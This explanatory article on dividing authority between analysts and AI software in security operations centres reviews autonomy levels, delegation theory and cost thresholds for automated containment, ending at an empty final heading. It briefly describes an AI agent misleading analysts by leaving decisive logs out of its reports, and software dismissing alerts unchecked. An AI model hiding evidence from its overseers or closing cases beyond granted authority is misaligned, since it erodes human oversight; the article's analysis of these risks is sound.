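# Shared control between people and AI in cyber defence

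## What a security operations centre does and which of its decisions can be handed over

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, with its procedures and tools, that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations run their own, while others pay a managed provider, a company whose staff watch the networks of many customers. Detection tools send the analysts alerts, which are notices that some activity may be an attack. The analysts who judge these alerts usually work in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which tier 1 makes the first judgement on an alert, tier 2 investigates the alerts that tier 1 passes up, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for intruders whom no alert has revealed.

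SOCs receive far more alerts than analysts can examine carefully, and very few of them come from successful attacks, so software does part of the work. Shared control concerns which part the software does and how people supervise it.

### One login, from detection to closure

In a hypothetical case, somebody signs in to a finance clerk's account at 02:10 from a country where the company has no staff.

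The sign-in service writes a log entry, which goes to the SIEM (security information and event management), a platform that collects logs from across the organisation and makes them searchable. A SIEM runs stored queries on a schedule and turns the matches into alerts, as *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms practitioner guidance* (2025) explains. One such query looks for sign-ins from unusual countries, and this sign-in matches it. No person makes a decision at 02:10, because people decided beforehand which logs to collect, what the query looks for and how unusual a country has to be. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs and found them doing this work throughout, writing rules, adjusting thresholds and retuning both when too many alerts came in.

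A filter may sit between the SIEM and the analysts, suppressing alerts that resemble earlier harmless ones. If it suppresses this alert, no analyst sees it. If it lets the alert through, a tier-1 analyst does the triage, which is the first decision on whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it for investigation. She looks up the reputation of the foreign address, searches the SIEM for other activity involving it, identifies the device, and checks whether the clerk is travelling.

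She spends most of her time on those lookups. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen months in a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as tier-1 analysts. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next and waiting, and only a small fraction of it making judgements. The researchers therefore built an AI agent, a system based on a language model that chooses its own next steps and uses tools to carry them out. The agent runs the searches and drafts a report, and the analyst then decides and closes the ticket.

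The clerk has no travel booked and does not answer the phone, so the tier-1 analyst escalates the case. A tier-2 analyst checks the endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs do on each computer and can cut the machine off from the network. The clerk's laptop has been idle since six in the evening, so somebody else has the password. The mail logs show a new rule that forwards invoices to an outside address. The analyst concludes that an intruder controls the account. She could force a new password, end the open sessions, disable the account, or isolate the laptop as well, and she chooses to disable the account.

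Playbook software, known in the trade as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), carries that out. When set conditions are met, the software runs a playbook, which is a fixed, pre-written sequence of steps: disable the account, end its sessions, tell the help desk. In the morning colleagues delete the forwarding rule, give the clerk a new password and close the case.

### Gathering, judging, choosing, carrying out

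The login case contains four jobs that a SOC can hand over separately: gathering evidence, judging it, choosing a response and carrying the response out. SOCs hand over different combinations of these jobs. Banstola and colleagues' agent gathers evidence and drafts the report. A managed provider often gathers and judges the evidence but goes no further, because the customer decides how to handle an incident. A lead analyst at one provider told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We don't have the authority to shut down communications". A playbook that an analyst starts by hand only carries out the response.

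Evidence gathering can be handed to an AI agent with little risk of direct damage. Every tool that Banstola and colleagues gave their agent was read-only, so a failed run wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the systems that the SOC depends on. The agent can still mislead the analyst, because its choice of searches determines what the analyst sees. An analyst who reads a tidy report with the decisive log missing may close a real attack in good faith. To make the evidence easy to check, the researchers presented it in the form an analyst would have produced by hand, with screenshots of the lookups.

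### Dismissal and containment

Discussions of automated defence mostly concern containment, an action that limits an attack at once, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account. They focus on containment because a mistake can disrupt legitimate work. If the clerk really was abroad, disabling the account stops them from working, and isolating a payment server by mistake stops the business. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most SOCs want to avoid any automated decision that could disrupt the business, because false alarms have made them distrust their detection tools.

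Dismissal gets less attention and arguably deserves more. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may receive no further review, so a wrong dismissal lets the attack proceed undetected. A wrong containment disrupts work, so people notice it within hours, and staff can usually undo it. Reopening a dismissed ticket is even easier, but nobody has a reason to do it because users see no disruption to report.

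This matters for the popular rule that software may freely do whatever is easy to reverse. Sasha Slankamenac of the technology firm Dariel, who set out a version of that rule to IT-Online, would let an agent isolate a single computer with little or no approval and would narrow its authority as actions become harder to undo. He also counts closing "obvious false positives", with the reason recorded, among the places where AI already helps. AI may help there, but a test of reversibility makes dismissing an alert look harmless, even though a wrong dismissal can give an intruder time that cannot be taken back.

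### Three modes of supervision

Suppose now that software has judged the 02:10 login hostile by 02:14, and that the next step is to disable the clerk's account.

Under *approval before action*, often called human in the loop, the software sends its proposal and evidence to the analyst on duty and does nothing until she agrees. If she is busy with another case, the intruder keeps access to the account in the meantime.

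Under *supervision with veto*, or human on the loop, the software disables the account at 02:14 and the analyst sees this on her screen. She can restore the account straight away, but only if she is watching. She might do so because she knows something the logs do not show, for instance that the clerk flew out yesterday on a trip nobody booked through the company.

Under *audit afterwards*, or human out of the loop, the software disables the account without anyone checking first. If the clerk is innocent, they find out in the morning. On Friday a reviewer reads the record and may change the conditions under which the software disables an account.

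In practice, the modes differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under approval before action, the account stays open, and the harm depends on how fast the intruder moves, whereas under the other two modes the account stays shut. One SOC can use all three modes at once for different actions. Some frameworks divide the range more finely into numbered levels of autonomy. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) uses five.

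The modes of shared control are poorly suited to dismissing alerts. If an analyst must approve every proposed closure and checks each one properly, she still has most of her old workload. A veto is hard to use because dismissing an alert triggers no action for her to stop. The remaining option is to audit a sample of the closed alerts, but the numbers involved make that difficult too.

### Delegated authority before language models

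Software was already making some of these decisions before AI agents. Firewalls block traffic without human approval, and SOAR software has run playbooks for years. The best-documented case is the SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, uses four years of its network alerts. In 2020 the SOC installed a "black hole router", which blocks outside addresses when their behaviour matches a high-confidence pattern. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the router and accompanying firewall rules did all four jobs for this narrow class of cases, handling 6,474,204 alerts, 44.9% of the total, with no analyst involved.

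Although the rules were deliberately conservative, they still blocked harmless traffic. Alerts with a legitimate explanation, such as scans by outside security vendors, made up 17.5% of all alerts in the period and roughly two in five of those blocked. Blocking an outside scanner probably does little harm, which may be why the SOC could tolerate these mistakes.

In November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password, and the first alert followed at 03:44. The router automatically blocked the attacker's scans from outside, but the decision to cut off the compromised server was left to an analyst, who made it at 07:11. By then the server had spent almost three and a half hours scanning other networks and guessing passwords.

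With a firewall rule or a playbook, a person decides in advance how to handle a whole class of cases, and the software only recognises the class. Slankamenac writes that generative AI adds the ability to read context, combine evidence from different sources and choose between possible actions. The agent then makes the choice during the incident, and the people who authorised it cannot list beforehand everything it will do with that authority.

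People who hand over a decision remain responsible for it. In the university SOC, a human analyst has to close each ticket and answer for the result, even if the agent supplied wrong information, which is why Banstola and colleagues expect analysts to check its work. Where software closes tickets alone, responsibility falls on whoever set the permissions and on the organisation that allowed them. Legal liability is a separate matter.

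Separating the power to decide from responsibility for the outcome also distorts judgement, even with no AI involved. Analysts at managed security providers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they felt pressure to report every suspicious alarm to the customer, for fear of fines or of looking incompetent. They would be blamed for a missed attack, while much of the burden of a false alarm falls on the customer.

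### How many alerts, and how many are harmless

Yang and colleagues also supply the best available figures on volume. Their SOC had nine members and watched thousands of servers. It received about 134,000 network alerts a day from April 2018 to August 2020, and about 25,000 a day in the later period with the automatic blocking, which still left 13,764 a day for people. That is some 1,500 for each member of staff. For the later period the researchers sorted the alerts by cause:

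| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True attack: the attacker got in or did damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt: malicious, but it failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger: the rule matched correctly, and the activity was legitimate | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

About half the alerts were demonstrably harmless, and another quarter recorded attacks that failed. The unknown quarter could include attacks that the SOC missed. The 0.01% is less reliable than it looks, because the database intrusion of November 2021 alone set off 1,101 alerts and may account for nearly the whole first row. The total also depends on the counting method. The monitoring tool combines many scans from one address into a single alert, and counting the scans separately raised the total from 14.4 million to 49.5 million. The data come from one research network, open to connections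 from anywhere in the world, and leave out alerts from software on individual computers. A company behind a strict firewall would see a different mix of alerts.

Auditing a random sample of alerts is a poor way to check for missed attacks because true attacks are rare. A sample of 1,000 alerts from this SOC would most likely contain none from a successful attack, so a clean audit would be very weak evidence that no attacks were missed.

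A much more famous figure is that 99% of alerts are false positives. Its best-known source is a paper by Alahmadi and colleagues that has the figure in its title. Nobody measured it; one interviewee, a lead analyst at a British managed provider, said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that such alarms were mostly benign triggers, where the tool works correctly but the alert is useless to the analyst. One interviewee's example was a rule that flags outdated versions of Java. The rule is right every time, but many companies have chosen to keep running outdated Java.

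The number is older than that interview. In *Using Root Cause Analysis to Handle Intrusion Detection Alarms*, Julisch (2003) cited earlier practitioners and researchers for the claim that "up to 99%" of intrusion detection alarms were false, meaning that benign events had mistakenly triggered them. In 2025, Mohsin and colleagues wrote that studies show "up to 99%" for SOC alerts in general. Practitioners' own estimates vary widely. In the small survey that Alahmadi and colleagues ran before their interviews, one respondent put genuine threats at one in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

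A detector can be right about 99% of logins even when 99% of its alerts are false. Suppose ten of 100,000 logins are hostile, and a detector catches 99% of the hostile logins and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones. Ndichu and colleagues trace the description of this base-rate problem to the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson and count the problem among the main causes of alert fatigue.

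Mohsin and colleagues also repeat the claim that SOC teams face 4,484 alerts a day and ignore 67% of them. The figures probably come from a Vectra AI survey of 2,000 analysts. Security Magazine's *90% of SOC analysts believe current threat detection tools are effective* (2023) reports on that survey. The figures are weaker evidence than logs because they are analysts' own estimates, gathered by a company that sells detection tools.

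Under this load, analysts develop alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues define it by three quantities, any of which may exceed what a given SOC can tolerate: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Tired analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity, or relying on the severity score that the tool assigns. An analyst who opens only the alerts marked "high" lets the scoring software dismiss the rest, though it may well be that nobody in the SOC decided to give it that authority.

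## Models that divide authority between analyst and machine

A SOC that hands work to software needs a way to record how much authority the software has. Most schemes derive from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of underwater robots, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They reviewed how people control remote vehicles with mechanical arms when a computer does some of the work itself, and ranked the ways of dividing a decision between operator and computer on a ten-level scale.

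### Ten levels for a single decision

The list usually circulates in a shortened form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
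| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person at all |

Suppose software has judged the 02:10 login to the finance clerk's account hostile. At level 5, the software disables the account only if the analyst agrees. At level 6, it announces that it will disable the account in two minutes and does so unless she objects. These adjacent levels therefore produce opposite results when the analyst is too busy to respond.

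Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the analyst finds out. This matters because she cannot reverse an action she doesn't know about.

The numbers only rank the levels. Levels 2 to 4 differ in the number of options on the screen, levels 5 and 6 in the form of consent, and levels 7 to 9 in the notice given. The scale doesn't measure a single quantity, so level 8 can't be read as twice level 4. Sheridan himself seems to have been uneasy about the list's reception. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes his later remark that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

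### A different level at each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the levels of automation but allowed a system to have more than one. They split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The stages correspond closely to the four jobs in the login case.

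Consider a phishing case. An employee reports an email that asks staff to renew their passwords through a link. Copies of it sit in 40 mailboxes, and three people have clicked. A SOC might divide the work like this:

| Stage | Software | Analyst | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Finds all 40 copies, tests the link on an isolated machine, lists who clicked | Reads the results | High |
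| Analysing it | Rates the email as probable phishing and gives reasons | Checks the rating against the evidence | Medium |
| Choosing an action | Proposes removing the copies and resetting three passwords | Approves, changes or rejects the proposal | Low |
| Carrying it out | Runs the playbook | Confirms that it finished | High |

No single level describes this arrangement. It also lets the SOC change one stage without changing the others. If one of the three people is the finance director, a manager might require a phone call before anybody resets the director's password, while the software keeps collecting evidence as before.

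However, the table only describes what happens when the software rates the email as phishing. If the software rates it as harmless, it proposes nothing, so the analyst has nothing to approve. Low automation in the third stage then gives no protection, because the software already dismissed the email in the second. A SOC that believes it approves every action may have left all dismissals to the software. To keep control of them, it has to send emails rated harmless to an analyst too, which brings back much of the workload.

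Under the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, a SOC would set the level of automation for each stage by first considering the effects on people: mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. It would then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do. This order may surprise a security manager, who would probably start with reliability. The effects on people come first because automation changes the work left to the operator, so even a reliable tool can leave someone with a job that is hard to do well.

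Some experimental evidence supports treating stages separately. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment on a dynamic control task, compared arrangements in which people, a system or both together generated and selected options. Performance was significantly worse when person and system generated the options jointly than when either did it alone. Automating the selection lowered workload and improved situation awareness but barely helped performance. The task was not alert triage, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. Still, the result for joint generation is hard to reconcile with any scheme that places shared work halfway between manual and automatic.

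### A formula for autonomy in the SOC

Mohsin and colleagues built their framework for SOCs specifically. They took its levels from the scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes for self-driving cars, and they attached to each level a range of a number A, for autonomy:

| Level | A | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | about 0 | Analysts handle all alerts and responses |
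| 1, assisted | 0.2–0.4 | Software ranks alerts and recommends steps; analysts decide |
| 2, semi-autonomous | 0.4–0.6 | Software prepares a response and waits for approval of critical actions |
| 3, conditional | 0.7–0.8 | Software acts on defined tasks; analysts supervise and take the exceptions |
| 4, fully autonomous | 0.9–1.0 | Software handles incidents from start to finish; analysts audit and set policy |

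Three formulas connect autonomy, human involvement and trust. The first is

A = 1 − (λ1·C + λ2·R)(1 − T)

Here C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the trust in the system, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ1 and λ2, also between 0 and 1, set how much complexity and risk count. Autonomy falls as complexity and risk rise, but greater trust reduces this effect.

The second formula gives H, the degree of human involvement:

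H = 1 − A

The third builds up trust from three parts:

T = α1·E + α2·P + α3·(1 − U)

E is explainability (how well people can follow the system's reasons), P is the system's performance history, and U is its uncertainty. The weights α1, α2 and α3 add up to 1.

Two cases show how the first formula works, with both λ weights at 0.5 and illustrative values for the rest. Blocking an internet address already known to be malicious is simple and fairly safe, and software has a good record at it, so let C = 0.1, R = 0.2 and T = 0.9. The weighted sum of complexity and risk is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Multiplying by 1 − T = 0.1 gives 0.015, so H = 0.015 and A = 0.985. The software therefore blocks the address on its own, at level 4.

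An attack through a previously unknown software flaw might have C = 0.9, R = 0.9 and T = 0.2. The weighted sum is 0.9. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.72, so A = 0.28 and H = 0.72. This puts the attack at level 1, where the software advises and the analyst decides.

Both answers are sensible and fall inside the ranges that Mohsin and colleagues assign to these tasks, 0.8 to 1.0 for the known address and 0.1 to 0.3 for the unknown flaw. This agreement only weakly supports the formula, because anyone choosing the inputs can see which answer they ought to produce. The framework includes no procedure for scoring C or R, so two managers could rate the same task differently and have no way to show which rating was wrong.

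### Where the formulas break down

The formula is flawed when trust is high. If trust is complete (T = 1), the factor 1 − T is zero, so the penalty for complexity and risk disappears and autonomy (A) equals 1. Fully trusted software would therefore get full autonomy even over a decision such as shutting down a hospital network.

The formula also gives poor results when trust is just below perfect. If the known malicious address in the earlier example belonged to a cloud provider that also hosts the company's payroll, R would rise from 0.2 to 1. With everything else unchanged, autonomy would fall only from 0.985 to 0.945, still well within level 4. Whenever the two λ weights add up to 1 and trust is at least 0.9, A is at least 0.9 for every task. Risk therefore has little effect on autonomy when trust is high, which is when a manager is most inclined to hand over authority.

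A similar problem arises when trust is low. With both weights at 0.5, a task with C = R = 0.3 gets A = 0.7 even when trust is zero, so Level 3 would let a system that nobody trusts act on its own if the task is easy enough.

The formula can also produce values outside its own range. Mohsin and colleagues require the α weights to add up to 1 but place no such condition on the λ weights. If λ1, λ2, C and R are all 1 and T is 0, then A is 1 − 2 = −1, although by definition it cannot fall below 0. H, the level of human involvement, is then 2, twice its maximum. This is easy to fix by requiring that λ1 and λ2 add up to no more than 1. The problem with high trust needs a bigger change, such as a limit on autonomy for dangerous actions that applies however high trust is.

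The trust formula lets strength in one part compensate for weakness in another. If the three α weights are equal, a system that explains itself perfectly (E = 1) but has a poor record (P = 0.4) and reports little uncertainty (U = 0.2) scores T = 0.73. A system with a perfect record and no uncertainty, but no explanations, scores 0.67. The formula therefore gives more autonomy to a system that explains itself well but has a poor record than to one that has never failed but explains nothing, which is an uncomfortable result when the system is a language model.

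P is also hard to measure for software that dismisses alerts. The software can build up an excellent performance history simply because nobody has found its mistakes, and using that history in the formula would raise the software's autonomy further.

The levels themselves cause some of the difficulty. Their ranges leave A = 0.65 and A = 0.85 in no level and put 0.4 in two. More seriously, Mohsin and colleagues describe the software at level 2 as waiting for approval, at least before critical actions, but they also list levels 2 and 3 together as human on the loop, where the analyst watches and intervenes. If a SOC writes "level 2" into its policy, it is therefore unclear what happens when the analyst does nothing. The framework also lets software dismiss false positives automatically from level 2 up, although at level 2 the software still needs approval to isolate a critical server.

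### More automation with more control

The formula H = 1 − A is harmless if H means only the share of steps that a person performs, since people do fewer steps when software does more. But Mohsin and colleagues also describe H as the degree of human control. The formula then requires the strong assumption that every gain in autonomy reduces human control by an equal amount.

Shneiderman plots human control and automation as two separate dimensions rather than as opposite ends of one scale, so a design can be high on both. His example is a surgical robot, which gives a surgeon finer control than bare hands. He puts the Boeing 737 MAX at the other extreme, because its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down. The designers believed the software could not fail, left it out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override it.

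The same contrast could arise between two SOC products that isolate a laptop as soon as they detect an intruder. One pages the analyst on call, shows her the evidence and gives her a button that reconnects the laptop. The other logs the isolation, and someone has to call the vendor to undo it. Both act without approval and perform the same steps, so a formula based on complexity, risk and trust could easily give them the same A. It would then have to give them the same H, although only the first leaves the analyst in charge.

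Automation can increase an analyst's control when she has little to begin with. An analyst with hundreds of alerts to clear in a shift formally makes every decision, but she only has time to glance at most of the alerts. If software collects the evidence for her, both A and her chance of changing the outcome increase.

Shneiderman accepts that there is a real trade-off between automation and human control in some cases. Airbags and pacemakers have to act before any person could, so he classes them as high automation and low human control. Containing a fast intruder may belong in that category too, at least for the first seconds. His scheme provides no scale for human control, so it can show that two designs differ but not by how much. He also argues that the four-stage model still implies that full automation is the goal. That seems unfair, because Parasuraman and colleagues present the model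 as a way to decide which functions to automate and how far.

### What the cyber-range case study measured

Mohsin and colleagues tested their framework on a cyber range, a simulated network where teams practise attack and defence. This one represented a fictional port and had 55 virtual machines. In each exercise, four attackers faced ten defenders, who worked with CyberAlly, an assistant built on an OpenAI language model. The attackers falsified readings from water-depth sensors, interfered with a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and targeted an autonomous train.

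The researchers report that false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and mean time to respond from eight hours to 90 minutes. They also report that software created 75% of tickets, up from 10%. At first, analysts checked everything CyberAlly produced, and they gave it more freedom as it proved accurate.

This shows that a language model can be connected to ordinary SOC tools, and that a team can widen the model's authority in steps during an exercise. It is much weaker evidence that CyberAlly caused the gains. The researchers report no comparison group that faced the same attacks without CyberAlly. The defenders could also have improved with practice, and the developers had trained CyberAlly on data from exercises on the same range, an advantage it would lack on an unfamiliar network.

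The drop in false positives is hard to interpret without a figure for missed attacks, because a filter that closed alerts at random would also leave analysts with fewer false ones. The researchers write that misclassifications were rare and that analysts sometimes reversed unintended blocks, but they give no count of either.

The case study did not test the formulas either. It reports no values of A, C, R or T, so readers cannot check whether the team granted the level of autonomy that the formula prescribes. In the train scenario, CyberAlly isolated industrial controllers before suggesting a wider inspection. Isolating controllers sounds risky, so this step would have been a good place to show how R entered the decision. The team appears to have relied on its own judgement and on rules of engagement instead.

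### Granting authority by action, by case or by role

A manager can grant authority for one kind of action at a time, without using the formula. In a permission matrix, each row is a workflow, such as removing phishing emails or isolating computers. In each row, the manager sets separate levels of authority for reading data, changing a setting, sending a message, spending money and deleting something. The row also lists the person responsible for the software's actions and an expiry date, after which the software cannot act alone until that person renews its permission.

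An action counts as a change rather than a deletion if the software can restore what it altered without a saved copy. Isolating a laptop is a change, because the same tool can reconnect it. Killing a suspicious program is a deletion, because it permanently erases the contents of the program's memory, which may have been the only evidence of what the intruder was doing. A manager might let software isolate up to five workstations when a detection is highly reliable, but require approval for any server. Unlike the autonomy formula, this sets a limit that stays in place however much people come to trust the software.

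In such a matrix, closing an alert would count as only a change to a ticket. Reversibility is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong dismissal can do, so a SOC should give dismissal its own row with stricter conditions.

The A²C framework (automate, augment, collaborate), which Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues published in 2024, assigns authority by case. Software handles routine alerts alone. For harder alerts, it makes suggestions and the analyst decides. For complex threats, the analyst and the software explore the evidence together. The same action, such as disabling an account, can therefore fall under different modes in different cases. This suits a SOC better than one fixed setting, but it depends on recognising which alerts are routine, and intruders have an incentive to make their attacks look routine.

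Published accounts of A²C report different benefits. Mohsin and colleagues credit a prototype with reducing missed attacks, while Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, cite a 30% fall in the fatigue that analysts reported during triage exercises. Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues also criticise the framework for not explaining when or why to switch between its three modes.

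Yaich and colleagues, who work at a French research institute, Airbus Protect and the French electricity grid operator RTE, assign authority by role instead. They divided SOC work into 29 functions and classified each by the kind of thinking it takes, the attention it demands and the people it involves. Most of the functions turned out to need slow, deliberate thinking and close attention, and few looked like easy candidates for full automation. They then defined four kinds of AI agent:

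| Role | Level | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 1–2 | Recommends and summarises, never acts independently |
| Auto-Pilot | 2–3 | Carries out predefined actions under stable conditions |
| Companion | 3–4 | Reasons through difficult cases alongside the analyst |
| Operator | 4 and above | Decides and acts within set constraints, for instance in real-time containment |

The role names are easy to remember, and a new analyst would quickly grasp what to expect from an Assistant. The level numbers are less useful, because an agent at level 2 could be either an Assistant, which never acts independently, or an Auto-Pilot, which does. The Companion role describes a style of working more than a set of permissions, so an administrator would still have to decide which accounts the agent may disable. Yaich and colleagues have not yet built or tested prototypes of the roles.

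Their most practical addition may be a thirtieth function, supervising the agents themselves. Somebody has to check recommendations, challenge bad inferences, adjust thresholds and step in when a case is ambiguous. This work exists only because the SOC has automated something else, so any estimate of the hours an agent saves should subtract the hours spent supervising it.

### What is handed over besides the task

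Levels and matrices record which actions software may take. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), examined the relationship between delegator and delegate. In their theory, one agent delegates to another when it needs the other's action and includes that action in its own plan. An analyst who delegates containment to software, for example, plans her next steps on the assumption that the software will carry it out.

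The theory classifies delegation by how much it leaves the other party to decide. In closed delegation, the person specifies the action and the other party only executes it, as when a playbook disables an account and ends its sessions. In open delegation, the person specifies a goal and the other party works out how to reach it. Instructing an AI agent to "remove the intruder from the finance system" is open delegation, because the agent chooses the means, including means that the analyst may not have thought of and would have refused. Two agents with identical permissions can therefore hold very different amounts of authority, depending on whether people give them steps or goals.

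Delegation can also happen without agreement. Castelfranchi and Falcone call it weak delegation when somebody relies on what another party will do anyway, without having asked for it. An analyst who opens only the alerts marked "high" relies on the severity score in this way. No permission matrix will list such delegations, so to find them a SOC would have to look at what its analysts no longer check.

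### The dispute over levels

The best-known criticism of levels of autonomy came from the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), as quoted by Shneiderman, the Board conceded that the levels were attractive but judged them "unproductive" as "a scientific grounding for a developmental roadmap". The Board also complained in the report that the military was making too little use of automation, according to FAS's *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*.

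The Board's definition of autonomy, reproduced in Bornstein's (2015) *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, helps explain the objection. It describes autonomy as a capability that lets a particular action of a system be automatic or, within set boundaries, self-governing. If autonomy belongs to particular actions, a single level cannot describe a whole system whose actions differ in autonomy. The phishing case is an example, with high automation in two stages and low automation in a third. The Board recommended replacing the scale of levels with a framework of three facets, one of which concerns the scope of control.

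Defenders of levels can reply that a SOC can use them more modestly, as settings for its software. Software that can disable an account must be set to act, wait for approval, or do nothing. Managers have to choose the setting, administrators have to configure it, and an auditor should be able to check that the configuration matches the choice. A short list of levels gives them a common vocabulary. For this purpose the levels don't have to measure anything, but each must apply to a named action and specify what happens if nobody responds.

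That reply is persuasive for permissions but does not justify the ladder. Mohsin and colleagues recommend starting software at a low level and raising it as trust grows, and a permission matrix can include similar promotions, for example after a quarter without a wrong isolation. Such promotions again treat the levels as a roadmap, which the Board objected to. The evidence for a promotion can also be thin. Suppose software proposed 30 isolations in a quarter and analysts found all 30 correct. If the cases are independent, that record is still compatible with an error rate of nearly one in ten at the usual 95% confidence level. It is weak evidence about servers if all 30 machines were laptops, and no evidence about the attacks for which the software proposed no isolation.

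## When the machine should act, ask or wait

A manager who allows software to isolate computers must also decide how likely an attack must be before it does so. Suppose the software finds signs of an intruder on a machine while every analyst is busy. It can isolate the machine at once, or ask for approval and leave the machine running until somebody answers. The better choice depends on how likely the attack is, and on how much harm would come from isolating a clean machine or leaving a compromised one running.

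### The containment threshold

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, F the damage done by a wrongful containment, and D the damage an intruder does while the software waits for an answer. Assume for now that containment stops the attack completely and that the analyst always judges correctly once she gets to the case.

If the software acts at once, the organisation loses F whenever the activity was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If the software waits, the organisation loses D whenever the attack is real, so the expected cost is pD. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pD, which rearranges to

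p > F / (F + D)

In an invented example, isolating a clerk's laptop by mistake costs $500 in lost work, while an intruder on it would do $20,000 of damage before an analyst responded. The threshold probability of an intrusion is 500 / 20,500 = 0.024, so the software should isolate the laptop even if only one such suspicion in 40 turns out to be right. Isolating a central server by mistake costs $200,000 because the business stops. If an intruder there would also do $20,000 of damage, the threshold is 200,000 / 220,000 = 0.91. When the evidence puts the probability of an intrusion at 0.5, the software should therefore isolate the laptop but not the server.

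### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real analysts approve some wrongful containments and reject some that they should have approved. Let m be the share of real attacks that the reviewer misses, L the further loss from each miss, and a the share of wrongful containments that she approves. The costs are then:

| | Software acts at once | Software waits for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack (probability p) | 0 | D + mL |
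| Harmless activity (probability 1 − p) | F | aF |

Acting at once is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than p(D + mL) + (1 − p)aF, which gives a new threshold:

p > (1 − a)F / ((1 − a)F + D + mL)

Suppose the server's reviewer misses one attack in five (m = 0.2), each miss costs another $1,000,000, and she approves one wrongful containment in ten (a = 0.1). The threshold is 180,000 / (180,000 + 20,000 + 200,000) = 0.45, half of what it was with a perfect reviewer. Missed attacks cause nearly all of the drop. If she never missed an attack but still approved one wrongful containment in ten, the threshold would be 0.90.

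Experiments with analysts can supply values for m and a, but L, the cost of a missed attack, is mostly a guess, and the threshold depends heavily on it. The server's threshold is 0.82 if L is $100,000 and 0.15 if L is $5,000,000, so whoever estimates L is in effect deciding how much authority the software gets.

The formula also gives odd results when the reviewer approves almost everything. With a = 0.9 and the other figures unchanged, the server's threshold drops to 0.083, because there is little reason to wait for a reviewer who rarely refuses. But the formula only compares acting with asking. Leaving the server alone has an expected cost of p(D + L), which is less than the cost of isolating it whenever p is below F / (F + D + L), or 0.16 here. If p is 0.12, the expected cost is $176,000 for isolating the server, $184,800 for asking the reviewer and $122,400 for doing nothing. A SOC that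 uses the rule should therefore compare its recommendation with the cost of doing nothing, particularly where approval has become a formality.

### How fast intruders spread

D depends on how far the intruder gets before the analyst answers. The usual measure is breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint detection software, reports that criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025 and that the fastest took 27 seconds. It also reports a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

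These breakout times are a vendor's own measurements, and reports of fast intruders help sell automated containment. Breakout time can be measured only for intrusions that reached a second system, so the average leaves out intruders who never spread. The average also doesn't show how many intruders broke out within, say, five minutes, which a manager would need to know to set a time limit for approvals.

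For comparison, an analyst at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications cut off the compromised database server almost three and a half hours after the first alert, about seven times the average breakout time.

Suppose an intruder on the laptop does $2,000 of damage before breaking out and $20,000 if they have time to reach other machines. A SOC that responds within ten minutes would usually face the smaller loss, so its threshold for isolating the laptop is 500 / 2,500 = 0.2. A SOC that takes an hour faces the larger loss, so its threshold is 0.024. The slower SOC should therefore let its software act on much weaker evidence, even if both SOCs have identical laptops and software. If the intruder breaks out in 27 seconds, human approval would come too late at either SOC.

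### What the threshold leaves out

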